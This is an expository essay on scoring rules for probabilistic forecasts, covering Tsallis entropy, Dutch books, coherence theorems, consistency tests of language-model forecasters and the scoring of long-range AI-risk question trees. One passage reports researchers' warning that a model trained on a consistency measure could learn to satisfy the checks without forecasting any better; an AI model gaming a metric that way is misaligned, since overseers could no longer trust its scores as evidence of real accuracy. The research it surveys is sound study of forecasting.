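The mismatch between the pieces and the whole has an exact form, which involves a generalisation of Shannon entropy. For a number q other than 1, the *Tsallis entropy* of a set of probabilities is

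S_q = (1 − sum of p^q) / (q − 1)

As q approaches 1, Tsallis entropy becomes Shannon entropy, the expected log score of an honest forecaster. At q = 2, it is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the honest forecaster's expected Brier score when squared errors are summed over all possible answers. It is named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis, who wrote about it in 1988, but *A short characterization of relative entropy* (Leinster, 2017) traces it to a 1967 paper by Havrda and Charvát.

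Tsallis entropy obeys this chain rule:

S_q(whole) = S_q(first piece) + sum over x of p(x)^q × S_q(second piece given x)

Here x runs over the answers to the first piece, and p(x) is the probability of each. At q = 1 the weight is p(x), which is how often the second piece comes up after that answer. Averaging the scores on the pieces therefore gives the average score on the whole. At q = 2 the weight is p(x)², which is smaller, so the Brier score on the whole gives too little weight to later pieces.

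In the example of the bill, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.40, the Brier entropy is 0.375 for the first vote and 0.48 for the second. The chain rule gives 0.375 + 0.75² × 0.48 = 0.645, which is the entropy of the three endings. But the second vote takes place with probability 0.75, not 0.75², so the scores on the votes add up to 0.375 + 0.75 × 0.48 = 0.735 on average.

The weights have the same effect on mistakes. If a forecaster is right about the first vote and wrong about the second, the three-ending Brier score multiplies the penalty for that error by p² instead of p. Grace did so well on the whole question because her mistake was about a vote that takes place one time in ten, so the Brier score on the whole question multiplied her penalty by one hundredth.

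Furuichi proves the chain rule in a few lines in *Information theoretical properties of Tsallis entropies*. The proof replaces the ordinary logarithm with a "q-logarithm", (u^(1 − q) − 1)/(1 − q). The q-logarithm of a product uv is the q-logarithm of u plus u^(1 − q) times the q-logarithm of v. The factor u^(1 − q) equals 1 for every u only when q is 1. When u is 1/p(x), this factor is p(x)^(q − 1). Averaging over the answers x multiplies it by p(x), which gives the weight p(x)^q.

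The entropies of independent questions don't add up either. The entropy of a pair is the sum of the two entropies plus (1 − q) times their product. Two fair coins have a Brier entropy of 0.5 each, and the pair has 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. With ten coins, the separate entropies add up to 5, but the entropy of the whole sequence is about 0.999, because Brier entropy is always below 1.

Leinster shows that the rule for independent questions determines the Tsallis entropy, up to a constant factor. The proof uses the fact that the total can't depend on the order of the questions. Write H(X) for the entropy of question X and m(X) for the sum of its probabilities raised to the power q. Taking X first gives a total of H(X) + m(X)H(Y), and taking Y first gives H(Y) + m(Y)H(X). Setting these equal shows that H(X) divided by m(X) − 1 must be the same number for every question. At q = 1, m is always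 1 and the equation holds for any H. Leinster's characterisation of the ordinary relative entropy (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) therefore needs a further assumption that excludes wild functions like Hamel's.

### Rules that add up for some splits

An organiser can get equal totals for a single tree without using the log score. Smith and Bickel give methods for building additive rules that are also strictly proper, and relate these rules to corresponding properties of entropy. Only the log score meets their stricter standard of strong additivity.

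To build a composite score, the organiser chooses a tree and defines the score on the whole question as the sum of the Brier scores on its pieces. The totals then match on that tree by definition, and the rule is proper by the argument for fixed trees. But the score depends on the order of the questions. Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of 0.50, and gives B 0.50 if A happens and 0.10 if it doesn't. These imply a probability of 0.30 for B, and of 0.833 for A if B happens. If both happen, asking about A first gives a total Brier score of 0.500, and asking about B first gives 0.518. The log score is 1.386 in either order.

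For the bill, the order of the votes is a natural basis for the tree. Many other questions could be split in several ways, and two organisers could reasonably choose different trees.

If one formula is used to score every question and the totals must match under every split, the only proper score that works is the log score. Take a question with many possible endings, and let x be one of them. An organiser could first ask whether x will happen and then, only if the answer is no, ask which of the others will. If x happens, the second question is never asked, so the score on the whole question must equal the score on the yes-or-no question about x, which depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to x. The score is therefore local, and a proper local score that adds up has to be the log score. The Brier score doesn't add up under every split because it also depends on how the forecaster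 divided the remaining probability among the endings that didn't happen.

Parry calls a scoring rule *extensive* if it meets a weaker requirement, that scores add up for independent outcomes. He proves that a rule is extensive exactly when it comes from an entropy with the corresponding property. The Brier score does not meet even this requirement, as the two-coin example shows.

The Hyvärinen score, which Dawid and Musio describe, passes this test. It grades forecasts of continuous quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature. The forecaster states a density, which is a curve showing how likely each value is, and the score depends on the slope and curvature of the logarithm of that density at the value that occurred. If the quantities are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum with one term for each quantity, so the scores add up too. If they are related, changing one also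 changes the forecast for the other, and an extra term appears.

The advantage of rules like Hyvärinen's is that a statistician can use them without first working out the constant that makes the total probability 1, which may be very hard to calculate in a complicated model. This is possible because multiplying the whole density by a positive constant leaves the score the same.

### Reasons to keep the Brier score

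The main argument for the Brier score is that it limits the penalty for a single bad forecast. Suppose two people forecast 100 events, all of which happen. The first gives 99 of them a probability of 0.90 and the remaining one 0.001. The second gives all of them 0.85. The first has the better (lower) Brier total, 1.99 to 2.25, but the worse log total, 17.3 to 16.3. If the 0.001 was a typing error, the Brier ranking seems more sensible. If it was a considered judgement that someone might have relied on, the log score's heavy penalty is justified.

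Statisticians have a similar concern about bad data. Dawid and Musio consider how far a tiny amount of it can move an estimate chosen to give the best total score. The effect is limited under fairly mild conditions with the Brier score, but usually has no limit with the log score.

The Brier score also treats errors symmetrically. Giving a fair coin a 1 percent chance of heads adds an average of 0.240 to the Brier score, and so does giving a 50 percent chance to an event whose real chance is 1 percent. Under the log score, the first mistake adds 1.614 and the second 0.637. According to Bickel, Selten proved in 1998 that the quadratic rule is the only one with this symmetry. Whether it's desirable depends on what the forecasts are for. An engineer who puts the chance of a failure at 1 percent when it is 50 percent makes a more dangerous mistake than one who does the reverse.

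*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) shows that when two forecasts for a yes-or-no event miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the less confident one has a better expected log score, but their expected Brier scores are equal. The two rules can therefore rank two forecasts differently when their errors are nearly equal in size. If the true chance is 0.80, a forecast of 0.95 has a better expected Brier score than one of 0.64, but a much worse expected log score.

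*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) discusses the Brier score and related rules as alternatives to the log score for training language models, citing Selten's objections to the log score. A Brier score for a whole text would require the model's probability for every possible text, whereas adding up the Brier scores for the tokens requires only the probabilities of the possible next tokens at each point. The training text determines which predictions the model has to make, so the tree is fixed and the true probabilities still give the best expected total. But a model with limited capacity can't get every probability right, and training with the Brier score may leave it with different errors than training with the log score would.

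## When answers to the pieces contradict the answer to the whole

A forecaster's log scores on the subquestions add up to her log score on the whole question only if her answers are consistent. Suppose she gives the bill a 0.60 chance of passing the lower chamber and, if it passes there, a 0.25 chance of passing the upper. Asked separately whether the bill will pass both, she says 0.30, although her first two answers imply 0.15. If the bill passes both chambers, her log scores on the two votes add up to 1.897, but her log score on the whole question is 1.204.

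Contradictions like this arise easily when different people answer the pieces, or when an AI system answers each question in a new session without seeing its earlier answers.

### A bet that can't lose

Suppose the forecaster will trade at her own probabilities. A contract that pays 1 if the bill passes the lower chamber then costs 0.60, and a contract that pays 1 if it passes both chambers costs 0.30. The conditional contract costs 0.25 and pays 1 if both chambers pass the bill. If the lower chamber rejects it, the buyer gets the 0.25 back.

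A bettor sells her the contract on both chambers, buys the conditional contract, and buys a quarter of a contract on the lower chamber for 0.15. The table shows the bettor's profit.

| Outcome | Sell "both" at 0.30 | Buy the conditional contract at 0.25 | Buy a quarter of "lower" at 0.60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chambers pass the bill | −0.70 | +0.75 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Only the lower chamber passes it | +0.30 | −0.25 | +0.10 | +0.15 |
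| The lower chamber rejects it | +0.30 | 0 | −0.15 | +0.15 |

The two purchases together are equivalent to a contract on the bill passing both chambers. If the bill passes the lower chamber, the quarter contract pays 0.25, which covers the price of the conditional contract. If it doesn't, the bettor gets that price back and loses only the 0.15 paid for the quarter contract. The bettor therefore pays 0.15 for the equivalent of a contract that the forecaster buys at 0.30, and keeps the 0.15 difference whatever happens to the bill. If the forecaster's answer for both chambers had been below 0.15, the bettor could have made a sure profit by reversing all three trades.

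A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money in every outcome. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. According to Schervish and colleagues, he was wary of using bets to find out what people believe, because a forecaster might adjust her stated probabilities to what she thinks her opponent believes. He therefore proposed a second test, based on scores, with no opponent.

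### Beaten in every outcome

In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) prove a general version of this second test. Someone gives a probability to each event on a finite list, and an organiser scores each probability and adds up the scores. If the probabilities are incoherent, some coherent set has a lower total in every possible outcome. If they are coherent, every other set has a higher total in at least one outcome. This holds for any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier and log scores.

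If someone gives a probability of 0.60 to both "the bill will pass" and "the bill will fail", their Brier total is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whichever happens. Someone who gives 0.50 to each gets a total of 0.50 either way.

The proof is geometric. The two answers are the coordinates of a point in a square. The possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. The Brier total is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the actual outcome. Moving from (0.60, 0.60) to the nearest point on the line shortens the distance to both corners. With more events, the coherent forecasts fill a solid whose corners are the possible outcomes, and the same argument works. For other scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a *Bregman divergence*, a measure of separation that depends on the scoring rule. For the log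 score, this divergence is the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences for the separate events.

The organiser can use a different scoring rule for each event. If a rule is proper but not strictly proper, the coherent rival may only tie. For example, a rule that gives everyone zero always produces a tie.

Predd and colleagues left open whether the theorem holds for discontinuous rules, and Schervish and colleagues found an example where it fails. Their rule adds a penalty of 0.5 to the Brier score of any forecast on the wrong side of one half. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to an event and 0.7 to its opposite. Her total penalty is 1.15 if the event happens and 0.95 if it doesn't. Giving 0.5 to both totals 1.00 either way, which is worse than hers in the second case, and every other coherent pair totals more than 1.5 in one of the two cases. The only forecasts that beat hers in both cases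 are incoherent, such as 0.55 and 0.65. A bonus or penalty with a sharp threshold can therefore remove the guarantee that some coherent forecast beats an incoherent one in every case.

### Forecasts that are called off

The proof by Predd and colleagues covers only unconditional forecasts, so it doesn't apply directly to the bill. Schervish and colleagues extend the result to conditional forecasts. When the condition fails, they call off both the bet and the score. With continuous, strictly proper rules whose losses have a lower limit, a set of conditional and unconditional forecasts is open to a Dutch book exactly when some coherent set scores better in every outcome. Forecasting platforms also call off conditional questions when the condition fails.

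Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give a formula for the coherent rival whose guaranteed advantage under the log score is largest. For the forecaster who said 0.60, 0.25 and 0.30, this rival says 0.631, 0.342 and 0.216. Adding up the log scores on all three questions gives these totals:

| Outcome | Forecaster | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both chambers pass the bill | 3.101 | 3.068 |
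| Only the lower chamber passes it | 1.155 | 1.122 |
| The lower chamber rejects it | 1.273 | 1.240 |

The rival is ahead by 0.033 each time, even when the lower chamber rejects the bill and nobody scores the conditional forecast. But the guarantee applies only to the total. If the bill passes both chambers, the rival's forecast of 0.216 scores worse on the whole question than the forecaster's 0.30.

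### Measuring contradiction without waiting for the outcome

The 0.033 depends only on the three stated probabilities, so an overseer can calculate it before either vote. This is useful for questions that won't have an answer for decades.

Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the same number, which they describe as the largest profit a trader can guarantee. They imagine a market maker who moves the price with each trade, because at fixed prices a bettor could repeat a Dutch book indefinitely and win an unlimited amount. A trader who raises the probability of an event from p to q earns ln q − ln p if the event happens.

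Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, keep the prices fixed and limit the total stake to one unit instead. In one of their examples, a model gives probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges of a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, although the parts sum to only 0.7833. Buying a third of a unit of each part and selling a third of a unit of the combined range earns about 0.011 whatever the stock does. This is also the distance between the model's answers and coherent ones. Moving each answer by about 0.011 would make them coherent, and any repair must move at least one answer by at least that much.

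The two measures treat extreme probabilities differently. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.50 to an event and 0.60 to its opposite, and another gives them 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs sum to 0.10 away from 1. Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 0.05 in both cases. Paleka and colleagues' measure is based on the log score, so it is about 0.010 in the first case and 0.057 in the second.

Both measures also depend on which questions the overseer asks. Adding questions can raise Andrews and Sarkar's measure of incoherence but never lower it, so a low value on a short list of questions is weak evidence that a forecaster is coherent.

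### Consistency and accuracy in language models

Paleka and colleagues tested whether inconsistency predicts poor accuracy. They used ten checks, each based on a law of probability. One checks that P(A) times P(B given A) equals P(A and B), the rule the bill's forecaster broke. Another checks that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1, and another that two wordings of the same question get the same answer.

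The researchers collected 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and generated 1,000 more from news articles. A language model combined these into sets of logically related questions. The researchers put each question separately to models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama 3.1. Once the answers were known, they compared each model's average inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means that the more inconsistent models were less accurate.

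| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" lies within its logical limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two checks that involve splitting a question were among the best predictors, perhaps because they are harder to pass without thinking about the events. A model that answers 50 percent to everything passes the check on opposites but fails the product rule, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

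The correlations come from a small number of models, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, the correlation between the Brier score and errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlation for the product rule was considerably higher, while the correlation for the ten checks combined was only slightly higher.

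Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, failed the product-rule check on 41 percent of the sets built from platform questions and 66 percent of those built from news questions. A model failed a set if its answers were at least about as inconsistent as giving probabilities of 0.50 to an event and 0.60 to its opposite.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to correct the answers. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, sends GPT-4o-mini a question and some logically related ones, calculates the coherent set of answers that outscores the model's, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. This made the model's answers more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

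This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a better total score over the whole adjusted set. The program keeps only one answer from that set, and, as with the bill, that answer can get worse while the total improves. The guarantee is also for the log score, whereas the researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score.

Adjusting answers one at a time may not make them consistent. Suppose a model answers 0.5 to one wording of a question, 0.6 to a second and 0.7 to a third. If the program adjusts the first answer using the second, and the second using the third, it gets about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ.

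*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using the size of the best Dutch book as a training penalty, and a debate could reward consistency in a similar way. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on such a measure could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better. They suggest having an adversary choose checks that the model is likely to fail.

### How coherent models are in 2026

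Andrews and Sarkar gave each of 15 models a stock's returns over the past 60 trading days and asked for the probabilities of 14 events the next day, such as a rise of more than one standard deviation. They asked each question in a separate session.

The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, at least one of Mistral's 14 answers would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent. Rounding could account for a profit of only 0.00005. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the order of the models was largely the same on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

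Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions were more closely connected. Adding joint questions about two stocks raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, which is more than the model's average on the basic test. Adding a news headline to the prompt also made its answers less coherent, as did instructions on how to work out a forecast. Irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold.

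*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. For example, one sentence might imply another, contradict it or do neither. The researchers asked the models whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not.

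The probabilities Jev gave to a statement and its opposite missed a sum of 1 by 0.064 on average. Qwen's missed by 0.122 when it wrote them out, and by 0.293 when the researchers calculated them from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. With the second method, Qwen answered "no" to both the statement and its opposite in 196 of 480 pairs. Jev's probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, so adding up its answers to the pieces would overstate the chance of the whole.

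Some models do better on simple checks. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to almost exactly 1. A model can also look coherent just because it is confident, since answers near 0 and 1 leave less room for a discrepancy. To account for this, Li and colleagues also compared Jev and Qwen on pairs where both gave similar probabilities, and Jev was still more coherent.

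Neither of these 2026 studies asked for conditional probabilities, so the results of Paleka and colleagues are more direct evidence about splitting a question into successive pieces. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests models both in separate conversations and within a single chat, where they can see their earlier answers, and treats the single chat as the weaker test. Separate conversations are the relevant test for factored cognition, where separate copies of a model answer the pieces.

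### When the log score favours an impossible forecast

Statisticians who forecast quantities at several levels face a similar problem. The number of tourists visiting a country should equal the sum of the numbers visiting its regions, but separate forecasts for the country and the regions often don't add up. Adjusting the forecasts so that they add up is called *reconciliation*.

Panagiotelis, Gamakumara and colleagues (2020) prove in *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* that if the real quantities always add up, the log score is improper when incoherent forecasts are allowed. An incoherent forecast is a joint probability distribution that allows impossible combinations, such as a national total that differs from the sum of the regions. Such a forecast can get a better log score than the true distribution in every outcome.

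The proof uses the fact that the log score for a continuous quantity depends on a density, which can be greater than 1. Suppose a country has two regions and one forecaster knows the true distribution of visitors, in millions. A rival gives the same distribution for the regions but forecasts the national total as their sum plus a small error with a standard deviation of 0.1 million. The actual total equals the sum, so the error is zero, where the rival's density is 3.99. If the organiser scores the first forecaster by the density for the regions and the rival by the density for all three numbers, the rival's score is lower, and therefore better, by ln 3.99, or 1.38, in every outcome. A smaller nonzero error would increase the rival's advantage. If the organiser counted single visitors instead of millions, the same rival would lose by 12.4. The comparison is meaningless because the first forecaster's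 density covers two dimensions and the rival's covers three.

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which concerns probabilities of events. Probabilities never exceed 1, and any probability a forecaster puts on an impossible ending of the bill leaves less for the possible ones.

The log score also remains suitable for comparing two coherent forecasts of continuous quantities. Scoring the whole hierarchy instead of just the regions then changes every forecaster's score by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. For comparisons that include incoherent forecasts, Panagiotelis and colleagues recommend the *energy score*, which is based on distances between the forecast and the outcome and is proper in this setting. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) uses it instead of the log score for this reason. However, the energy score's ranking can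 depend on whether the organiser scores the regions alone or the whole hierarchy.

### Coherent answers can all be wrong

Checking for contradictions can show that something is wrong with a set of answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent, and whose answers are all perfectly consistent with each other.

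An incoherent forecaster can also beat a coherent one. Suppose a coherent forecaster gives the bill a 0.90 chance in each chamber and a 0.81 chance of passing both. If the lower chamber rejects it, her log scores add up to 3.96, which is worse than the 1.27 of the forecaster who said 0.60, 0.25 and 0.30. The theorem guarantees that some coherent set of forecasts would have beaten the incoherent one, but not that every coherent set would.

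A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is wrong. She could lower her forecast for the whole question to 0.15, or raise her forecast for the upper chamber to 0.50. Either change would make her forecasts coherent, but the two imply very different chances for the bill, and only evidence about the two chambers can show which is better.

*Coherence is not enough* (Hu and Kang, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. In its example, two stores expect average demand of 40 and 60 units, but management sets the total at 85. Six reasonable ways of making the figures add up give the first store from 27.5 to 51.1 units. If the stores stock these amounts, the expected cost of shortages and unsold goods ranges from 91 to 147, although all six answers pass the same consistency check.

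## Forecasting question trees

The ultimate question in the Forecasting Research Institute's trees about AI risk stays open until 2100, so an organiser has to grade forecasters on earlier subquestions and decide which subquestions are worth asking. The log score is useful for both tasks.

### Building a tree

McCaslin and colleagues developed their trees between May 2022 and October 2023. Each of the 24 interviews lasted about an hour. The interviewee thought of events that could happen by about 2030 and would greatly raise their probability of human extinction from AI, then picked the best one and said how likely extinction would be if it happened. The interviewee did the same for two later dates, often 2050 and 2070, so that the events formed a path of increasingly strong warning signs. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

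A separate team then wrote the 75 questions. One of them, "administrative disempowerment", resolves positively if AI systems do any of several things by 2030, such as preventing at least 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters gave snap judgements on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. Partly based on these judgements, the researchers chose 13 questions for closer study. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

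These answers connect each event to extinction separately, but a tree with several levels also needs forecasts for combinations of events. The researchers took four of the most informative questions and asked about all 16 combinations of yes and no. The seven superforecasters who responded gave extinction an average chance of 0.94 percent. That figure would be 10.7 times as high if all four events happened and 0.3 times as high if none did.

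### Scoring a conditional pair

Forecasting sixteen combinations is a lot of work, and platforms usually ask about one condition at a time. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of whether Alphabet's market value will fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters give one probability that it will if Microsoft's search engine Bing has more than 5 percent of the market in March 2024, and another if Bing doesn't. The Metaculus community's answers were 56 and 44 percent.

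Metaculus scores only the branch whose condition comes true and annuls the other. If Bing falls short and Alphabet's value drops anyway, only the 44 percent forecast counts. As with the two votes on the bill, the log scores on the condition and on the scored branch add up to the log score on the combination. In Metaculus' *Conditional Cup*, a 14-month tournament, forecasters predicted both branches of about 60 such questions.

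Because a branch is annulled when its condition isn't met, it affects the expected total only in proportion to the probability of that condition. Two of the four events in McCaslin and colleagues' tree are an expert panel judging extinction-level pathogens feasible, and AI killing more than a million people without an effective global response. The superforecasters gave a 2.82 percent chance that both would happen, and a 6.21 percent chance of extinction if they did. If someone with these beliefs reports 0.94 percent for the branch instead of 6.21, her expected score is worse by 0.066 if both events happen, but by only 0.0019 overall.

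A single log score on the complete forecast would penalise this mistake just as lightly, so the annulment doesn't distort the score. It also gives forecasters no reason to be dishonest, as long as their forecasts don't affect whether the condition comes true. But in a tree about catastrophes, the rare branches are often the ones policymakers most want to understand, and a careful answer there improves a forecaster's expected score very little.

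A platform's displayed points may not add up even if it uses the log score. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, all the site's scores derive from the log score, but the "Baseline" score is rescaled so that spreading probability evenly earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. A forecaster who gave the bill 0.75 and 0.40 would earn 58 and −32 if both chambers passed it, for a total of 26. If Metaculus asked about the bill's three endings in one multiple-choice question, she would earn −10. The results differ because the rescaling adds 100 points per question and uses a unit that depends on the number of options.

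Metaculus's "Peer" score subtracts the average log score of the other forecasters, so these constants cancel. At any one moment, Peer scores add up if the same people answer every piece. However, Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open, and the pieces of a tree are open for different periods.

### A running total before 2100

Under the log score, each subquestion adds a term to the total when it resolves, and later events can't change that term. The sum of the terms at any point is the log score for the whole sequence of events so far. An organiser who adds up the scores in 2051 therefore knows exactly how much the subquestions resolved by then will contribute to the total for 2100.

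Suppose a tree has one question for 2030, one for 2050 and the ultimate question for 2100. Henry gives the 2030 event a probability of 0.20 and Irene gives it 0.50. It happens, so Henry scores 1.609 and Irene 0.693. Given the first event, Henry gives the 2050 event 0.60 and Irene gives it 0.30. It also happens, bringing the totals to 2.120 for Henry and 1.897 for Irene.

Irene's lead of 0.223 means that she gave the two events together a probability of 0.15, which is 1.25 times Henry's 0.12. By Bayes' rule, someone who initially trusted them equally and judges them only by these forecasts should now favour Irene by 5 to 4. The final scores can probably be compared only if humanity survives, and in that case Henry can overtake Irene only if she gave extinction a probability above 20 percent.

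A running total of Brier scores, by contrast, isn't part of the Brier score for the tree's complete set of endings.

The running total is exact only in a single tree, where each forecast takes account of the earlier answers. The series that McCaslin and colleagues posted on Metaculus instead has four conditional pairs, all about extinction but each under a different condition, so adding up their scores would count the ultimate question four times. In a single tree, forecasters would predict the first event, then the second given the answer on the first, and so on, and would predict extinction only once, given all four answers.

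Most of the running total also comes from questions that matter less than the ultimate one. On average, the superforecasters put the probability at 39 percent for the pathogen question and, in the main survey, 0.25 percent for extinction. If those probabilities are right, the expected log score is 0.669 on the pathogen question and 0.017 on extinction. A good total in 2050 would mostly show skill at predicting developments in AI.

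Two people can get the same score on every subquestion until 2100 and still disagree about extinction. The experts in the study put its probability at 16.8 percent on average, 67 times the superforecasters' figure. If both groups gave the same forecasts for the nearer events, their running totals would still be the same.

### How much a question can tell

Some questions would change a forecaster's mind about the ultimate question much more than others. McCaslin and colleagues measure this by the *value of information*, or VOI. Write C for the event in the nearer question and U for the ultimate outcome. The value of the nearer question is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the updated forecast for U from the original one, averaged over the two possible answers:

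VOI = P(C) × divergence if C happens + P(not C) × divergence if C does not happen

This is also the expected improvement in the log score on U from learning whether C happens. In the example of the bill, the forecaster gives passage through both chambers a 0.30 chance. That chance rises to 0.40 if the lower chamber passes the bill, a divergence of 0.023, and falls to zero if the lower chamber rejects it, a divergence of 0.357. The value of knowing the first vote is 0.75 × 0.023 + 0.25 × 0.357 = 0.106.

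The most valuable question possible would reveal U itself. Its value would be the entropy of U, which is 0.611 for the bill, so the first vote has 17 percent of the maximum value. McCaslin and colleagues use this percentage to compare people who start from very different forecasts. Someone who gives extinction a 0.1 percent chance can learn at most 0.008 on average, compared with 0.456 for someone who gives it a 17 percent chance.

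A question about a rare event can still have a high percentage of the maximum value. One superforecaster gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5 percent chance, but said that it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent. Half of this forecaster's probability of extinction therefore came from cases where that event happened, and the question had 25 percent of the maximum value.

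The researchers compared their 13 questions with ten questions about AI from Metaculus and Manifold, which they chose mainly because many people had forecast on them. On average, their questions for 2030 had nine times the value of the popular ones (p = .025). For 2050 to 2070 the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10).

This is modest evidence that the interviews produced better questions. Only seven or eight people rated each question, so single answers had a large effect. Administrative disempowerment had the highest average of the questions for 2030, at 3.55 percent of the maximum, but about 3.1 of those points came from one superforecaster who gave it 25 percent. The selection also favoured the new questions, because the same superforecasters had already helped to choose most of them from the list of 75. The popular questions hadn't been selected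 this way, and their writers weren't necessarily trying to make them informative about extinction.

The values also measure only how far people expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to. The researchers note that there is little evidence on how accurate people are at conditional forecasts or forecasts over such long periods, and their participants' first answers were often incoherent.

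Even the direction of an update can be uncertain. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely with administrative disempowerment as without it. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the study online, a commenter objected that such a warning might frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast on each question. It added that in a related study, a largely overlapping group said warnings involving many deaths would lower their estimate.

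In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues equate the divergence after a positive answer with the reduction in entropy. The two are equal only on average over both answers. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a candidate whose chance of winning an election falls from 90 to 50 percent after a scandal. The divergence is 0.737 bits, but the entropy rises by 0.531 bits because the result has become less certain.

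Suppose the scandal had a 20 percent chance, and the candidate is certain to win without it. If there is no scandal, the divergence is 0.152 bits and the entropy falls by 0.469 bits. Both measures average 0.269 bits over the two cases. The slip doesn't affect the study's results, which use the average divergence. It would matter to someone who graded a question by the change in entropy after a single answer, because the scandal would then have a negative value.

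### Why the values of separate questions don't add up

The values of two questions may not sum to the value of knowing both answers. Suppose the ultimate question is whether two fair coin tosses match. Knowing one result leaves the chance of a match at one half, so each result alone is worth 0 bits. Knowing both settles the question, so together they are worth 1 bit.

Duplicate questions have the opposite problem, because adding their values counts the same information twice. If an organiser asks the same thing twice in different words, each version has the full value on its own, but the second answer adds nothing to the first.

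The value of information is what information theorists call the *mutual information* between the nearer question and the ultimate one, and it has a chain rule:

value of both questions = value of the first + value of the second once the first answer is known

The last term is an average over the possible answers to the first question. For the coins, the rule gives 0 + 1 = 1 bit. For the duplicates, it gives the value of one version plus zero. For the bill, it gives 0.106 for the first vote and 0.505 for the second once the first is known, which add up to 0.611, the entropy of the whole question. The order of the questions doesn't affect the total, but it does affect each question's share, so whichever duplicate comes first gets the full value.

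McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that separate ratings can't show whether questions reinforce each other or overlap. The superforecasters' average ratings for the 13 questions sum to about 18 percent of the maximum, but the value of all 13 answers together could be higher or lower. The survey of 16 combinations provides the information needed to apply the chain rule, but only for four questions.

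How much two questions overlap can also depend on who is answering them. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes someone who thinks in terms of "institutional competence" and so treats questions about two crises as nearly the same. Another person judges separately how effective the government would be in each crisis, and so needs to answer both questions. An organiser who removes one question because it seems redundant to the first person would lose information about the other person's view.

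Metaculus changes the weights of highly correlated questions in its tournaments to account for overlap. The log score needs no such correction in a tree with conditional forecasts. If one question duplicates another, the right forecast for the second, conditional on the first, is 0 or 100 percent, and a forecaster who gives it adds nothing to her loss.

Dai and colleagues tested how well language models think of valuable questions. Eight models each wrote one nearer-term question for each of 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket. The researchers compared the Polymarket question's average price in the 24 hours before the model's question resolved with its average price in the 24 hours after. A single question's value can't be observed because only one of its answers occurs, but the average divergence between the two prices over many questions estimates the average value. The best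 model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for moments chosen at random and 0.129 for the best moments in hindsight.

One of the Polymarket questions was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Several models generated a subquestion about whether the police would arrest a suspect. When the police arrested two, the price rose from about 24 to 43 percent, a divergence of 0.135 bits. Another model generated a subquestion about whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later and moved the market by only 0.002 bits, because traders had already reacted to the arrests. As in the chain rule, the second subquestion got credit only for what it added to the first.

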